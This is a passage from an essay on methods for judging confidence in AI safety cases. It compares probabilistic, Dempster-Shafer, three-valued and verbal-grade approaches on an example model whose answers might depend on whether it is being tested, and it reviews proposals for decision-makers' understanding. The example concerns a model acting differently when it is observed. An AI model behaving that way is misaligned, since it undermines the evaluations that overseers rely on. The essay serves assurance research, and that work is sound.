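The consistency they present as an advantage makes the result reproducible, but it is not evidence of accuracy. All 50 instances have the same training, so they may share a mistake that further runs would repeat. Nobody knows which defeaters are justified, so there are no outcomes to compare with the estimates. The seven higher estimates are also too close together to help much in deciding which doubt to investigate first.

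Some of the defeaters are also poorly worded for this purpose. One is that serious attacks "may stay undisclosed". Taken literally, that is almost certainly true, because "may" means only that this could happen. If the panel saw that wording, its answer of 69% could mean several things.

A developer who wanted such a panel to assess M's label link could first test it on planted wrong labels, as with any other searcher. If the panel rated the wrong labels no more doubtful than the right ones, its figures would be useless, even if they varied very little.

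### Belief and ignorance

A probability of 0.5 can mean that an assessor has good evidence on both sides or no evidence at all. Dempster-Shafer theory separates these cases by letting the assessor assign part of their belief to "true or false, I don't know which". *Belief* in a claim is the share assigned to the claim itself, and the claim's *plausibility* is one minus the belief in its negation.

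For M, belief after the agent's finding is again 0.654, with 0.346 unassigned, and plausibility is 1 because nothing counts against the claim.

The theory can also represent conflicting evidence. Suppose a small experiment suggests that M's answers *do* depend on tests, and the assessor assigns 0.5 to that conclusion and leaves 0.5 unassigned. Dempster's rule multiplies the shares from the two sources, discards the combination in which the sources contradict each other (0.654 × 0.5 = 0.327), and rescales the rest to total 1. Belief in the claim falls to 0.486 and its plausibility to 0.743.

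Discarding contradictions can produce strange results when sources disagree sharply. Suppose one reviewer is 99% sure that a feature represents tests, another is 99% sure that it represents numbered instructions, and each gives the remaining 1% to "formal wording". The rule assigns full belief to "formal wording" because it is the only answer both reviewers allow, even though both considered it very unlikely.

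Researchers have proposed many replacements for the rule, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that the details remain unsettled. They object mainly that such methods try to judge an argument's soundness, the doubts about it and its strength all at once. The methods can also take a lot of work. Diemert notes that some quantitative methods need two to four inputs for each node, and that a real case can have about 500 nodes. An assessor would have to choose 1,000 to 2,000 numbers.

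### True, false or uncertain

A simpler approach avoids numbers altogether. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, call a claim true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong. Otherwise it is uncertain. Strong knowledge has to meet four criteria:

- The evidence points consistently in one direction, and somebody has looked for counter-evidence.
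- Its interpretation is clear and uncontroversial.
- The source is trusted and has no conflict of interest, or a trusted independent party has verified the evidence.
- The method is an established one, correctly applied, or independent experts have examined it and found it appropriate.

If the justification for an argument step is true, the parent claim takes the value of the argument below it. If the justification is false or uncertain, the parent claim is uncertain. In one example, a machine-learning tool finds as many cracks in photographs as human experts do. But the experts might find more cracks by inspecting the structure in person, and nobody has resolved that doubt. The claim that the tool matches a physical inspection is therefore uncertain, however good the test results are.

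M's label link would fail the fourth criterion unless independent experts had approved the way the interpreter wrote and checked its labels. If it failed, the agent's finding would leave the claim about M uncertain. The experiment that removed the signs of a test might meet all four criteria, which would make the claim true for the audited tasks. Extending the claim to customers' tasks would still depend on the scope sideclaim.

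Hafver and colleagues let a developer treat an uncertain claim as an assumption if there are reliable ways to enforce it, or to detect when it fails and respond. The developer of M could therefore monitor customers' tasks and restrict M when those tasks stopped resembling the audited ones.

These labels lose information. An assessor who is 90% sure of one link and 55% sure of another may have to call both uncertain, and the labels then don't show which link needs more work. The rule for false claims also needs care, because it lets one false subclaim make the parent claim false, which is a fallacy that Assurance 2.0 avoids.

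Hafver and colleagues point out that assessors could turn their rule into a probability by giving 0.5 to whatever the justification leaves open. The same correction produced 0.827 for M. They warn against this conversion because the result would look more precise than the knowledge behind it. They have not yet tested their method on real cases.

### Verbal grades

Assessors can instead grade confidence as low, moderate or high, as the later version of eliminative argumentation does. They then give each claim the grade of its weakest part. If M's label link is graded moderate and the other parts are graded high, the claim about M is graded moderate.

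This rule ignores how small doubts accumulate across steps. A chain of ten steps, each graded high, is also graded high. But if "high" means a 95% chance that a step holds, and the steps are independent, the chance that all ten hold is about 60%.

People also interpret words for confidence differently. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed partly because people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. As a counterexample, they cite the *Challenger* disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about how seals would behave in the cold.

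Diemert's method, Certus, combines the two approaches. Analysts grade their confidence with expressions such as "very high belief", and the software represents each grade as a range with blurred edges. The analysts also state how the grades combine at each step. This avoids false precision, but the analysts still have to choose the combining rules, and Diemert has evaluated the method only through his own analyses and a case study.

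The following table applies the methods to M. The numerical rows allow for the scope sideclaim that the agent's finding and the experiment share.

| Method | Agent's finding alone | With the behavioural experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the argument holds | 0.654 | 0.903 |
| Dempster-Shafer | Belief 0.654, plausibility 1 | Belief 0.903, plausibility 1 |
| Three values | Uncertain | True for audited tasks, uncertain for customers' tasks |
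| Verbal grades | Moderate | Moderate or high, depending on the rule for combining separate evidence |

The three-valued result is the most informative entry in the last column for deciding on deployment, because it shows that the scope sideclaim is the remaining problem. The numbers are better for judging how much each link would benefit from further work.

### What practitioners say

Of the 19 safety-case practitioners Diemert interviewed, 13 had a negative opinion of numerical confidence, one had a positive opinion, and five had no opinion or gave an unclear answer. All 19 had used peer review, but at most two had used a numerical method on a real system.

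Some doubted that the methods produce trustworthy results, and one said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". Others thought that a few figures could not capture the content of a detailed argument, or that two assessors would choose different inputs with no way to decide between them. One practitioner expected to have trouble explaining to a regulator what 86% confidence meant.

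Their objection was to the numbers and not to assessing confidence, which 16 of the 19 thought should be mandatory or at least recommended.

These opinions explain why few people use the methods, but they are weak evidence about how well the methods work. Eleven of the 13 critics knew of numerical methods but had never used one. Graydon and Holloway made a similar criticism of a favourable survey, in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that one method would make assessments more accurate. The experts had seen a presentation about it but had no data on whether its results were right.

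### Understanding as well as a score

A decision-maker can't tell from a score what to do about the remaining doubt. Suppose two versions of the case for M both score 0.80. In one, the main doubt is whether customers' tasks resemble the audited ones, so the developer could limit M to tasks that do. In the other, the main doubt is about the labels, and limiting M's tasks would do little to reduce it.

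In 2025, Barrett and colleagues recommended showing executives the quality of the evidence and argument, and the extent of scientific agreement, alongside any numerical estimate. They also advised stating the chance of failure, because people tend to take more risks when they hear "90% safe" than "10% unsafe".

A well-presented case can still go unread or be misunderstood. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. Barrett and colleagues argue in their August 2026 paper on understanding that this danger is growing. Writing a good safety case used to show that its authors understood the system. Now an AI system can produce a coherent document that nobody understands, and the people who should examine it are under pressure to move quickly.

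Their remedy is a Personal Understanding Statement, in which the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make a particular decision and gives evidence for that claim. The statement covers the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to consider. The decision-maker should be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. For M, she might have to predict how the argument would change if customers' sessions lasted for hours.

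She can rely on simplifications that are "true enough" for the decision. Treating the replacement model as M may be true enough for choosing which features to switch off in an experiment, because the experiment tests M itself, but not for concluding that no test feature influenced M's answers.

Nor does she have to understand every part directly. She may defer to someone else if she knows what that part contributes to the case and can defend her reasons for trusting the person who produced it. Whatever she does not grasp goes into her register of gaps. Some entries for M might be:

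| Item | Her grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the transcoders' training works | Its role only | No, if tests on M check the result | Record the gap |
| Whether influence through attention matters | Partial | Yes | Wait for the paired interventions on M |
| Why the agent dropped a hypothesis about "numbered instructions" | None | Yes | Ask an engineer to repeat the failed experiment |

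Gaps can remain if they do not affect the decision. Any other gap is a reason not to go ahead unless it is resolved or covered by justified deference.

Barrett and colleagues also propose tests to prevent a decision-maker from approving a case merely because it reads well. She might have to defend the argument without AI help, or find the flaw in a plausible AI-written analysis. For M, the developer could insert an error into a copy of the agent's report and see whether she noticed.

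The researchers tried the methodology on two scenarios. In the first, they worked through the roles at a fictional robotics company deciding whether to let an AI coding agent write software for robots that work beside people. The second was the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which they chose for its high stakes and uncertainty. They found that they could apply the methodology to both, and that looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the system's design as well as the safety argument.

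No real decision-makers took the tests in the trials, so the trials can't show whether the tests distinguish someone who understands a case from someone who has memorised it, or whether better understanding leads to better decisions. By the standard Graydon and Holloway applied to numerical methods, this method also needs validation.

Deference is also harder to justify when an AI performs a step. The decision-maker may defer to an interpretability engineer about the label link, but the engineer may not have examined the labels either and may be relying on the AI interpreter. Neither can then justify their trust by pointing to a person who understands that part. They could instead cite how often the interpreter found test features that engineers had planted in copies of M. That detection rate is itself a number, and the decision-maker would need to understand how the engineers measured it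 and why it should apply to M.
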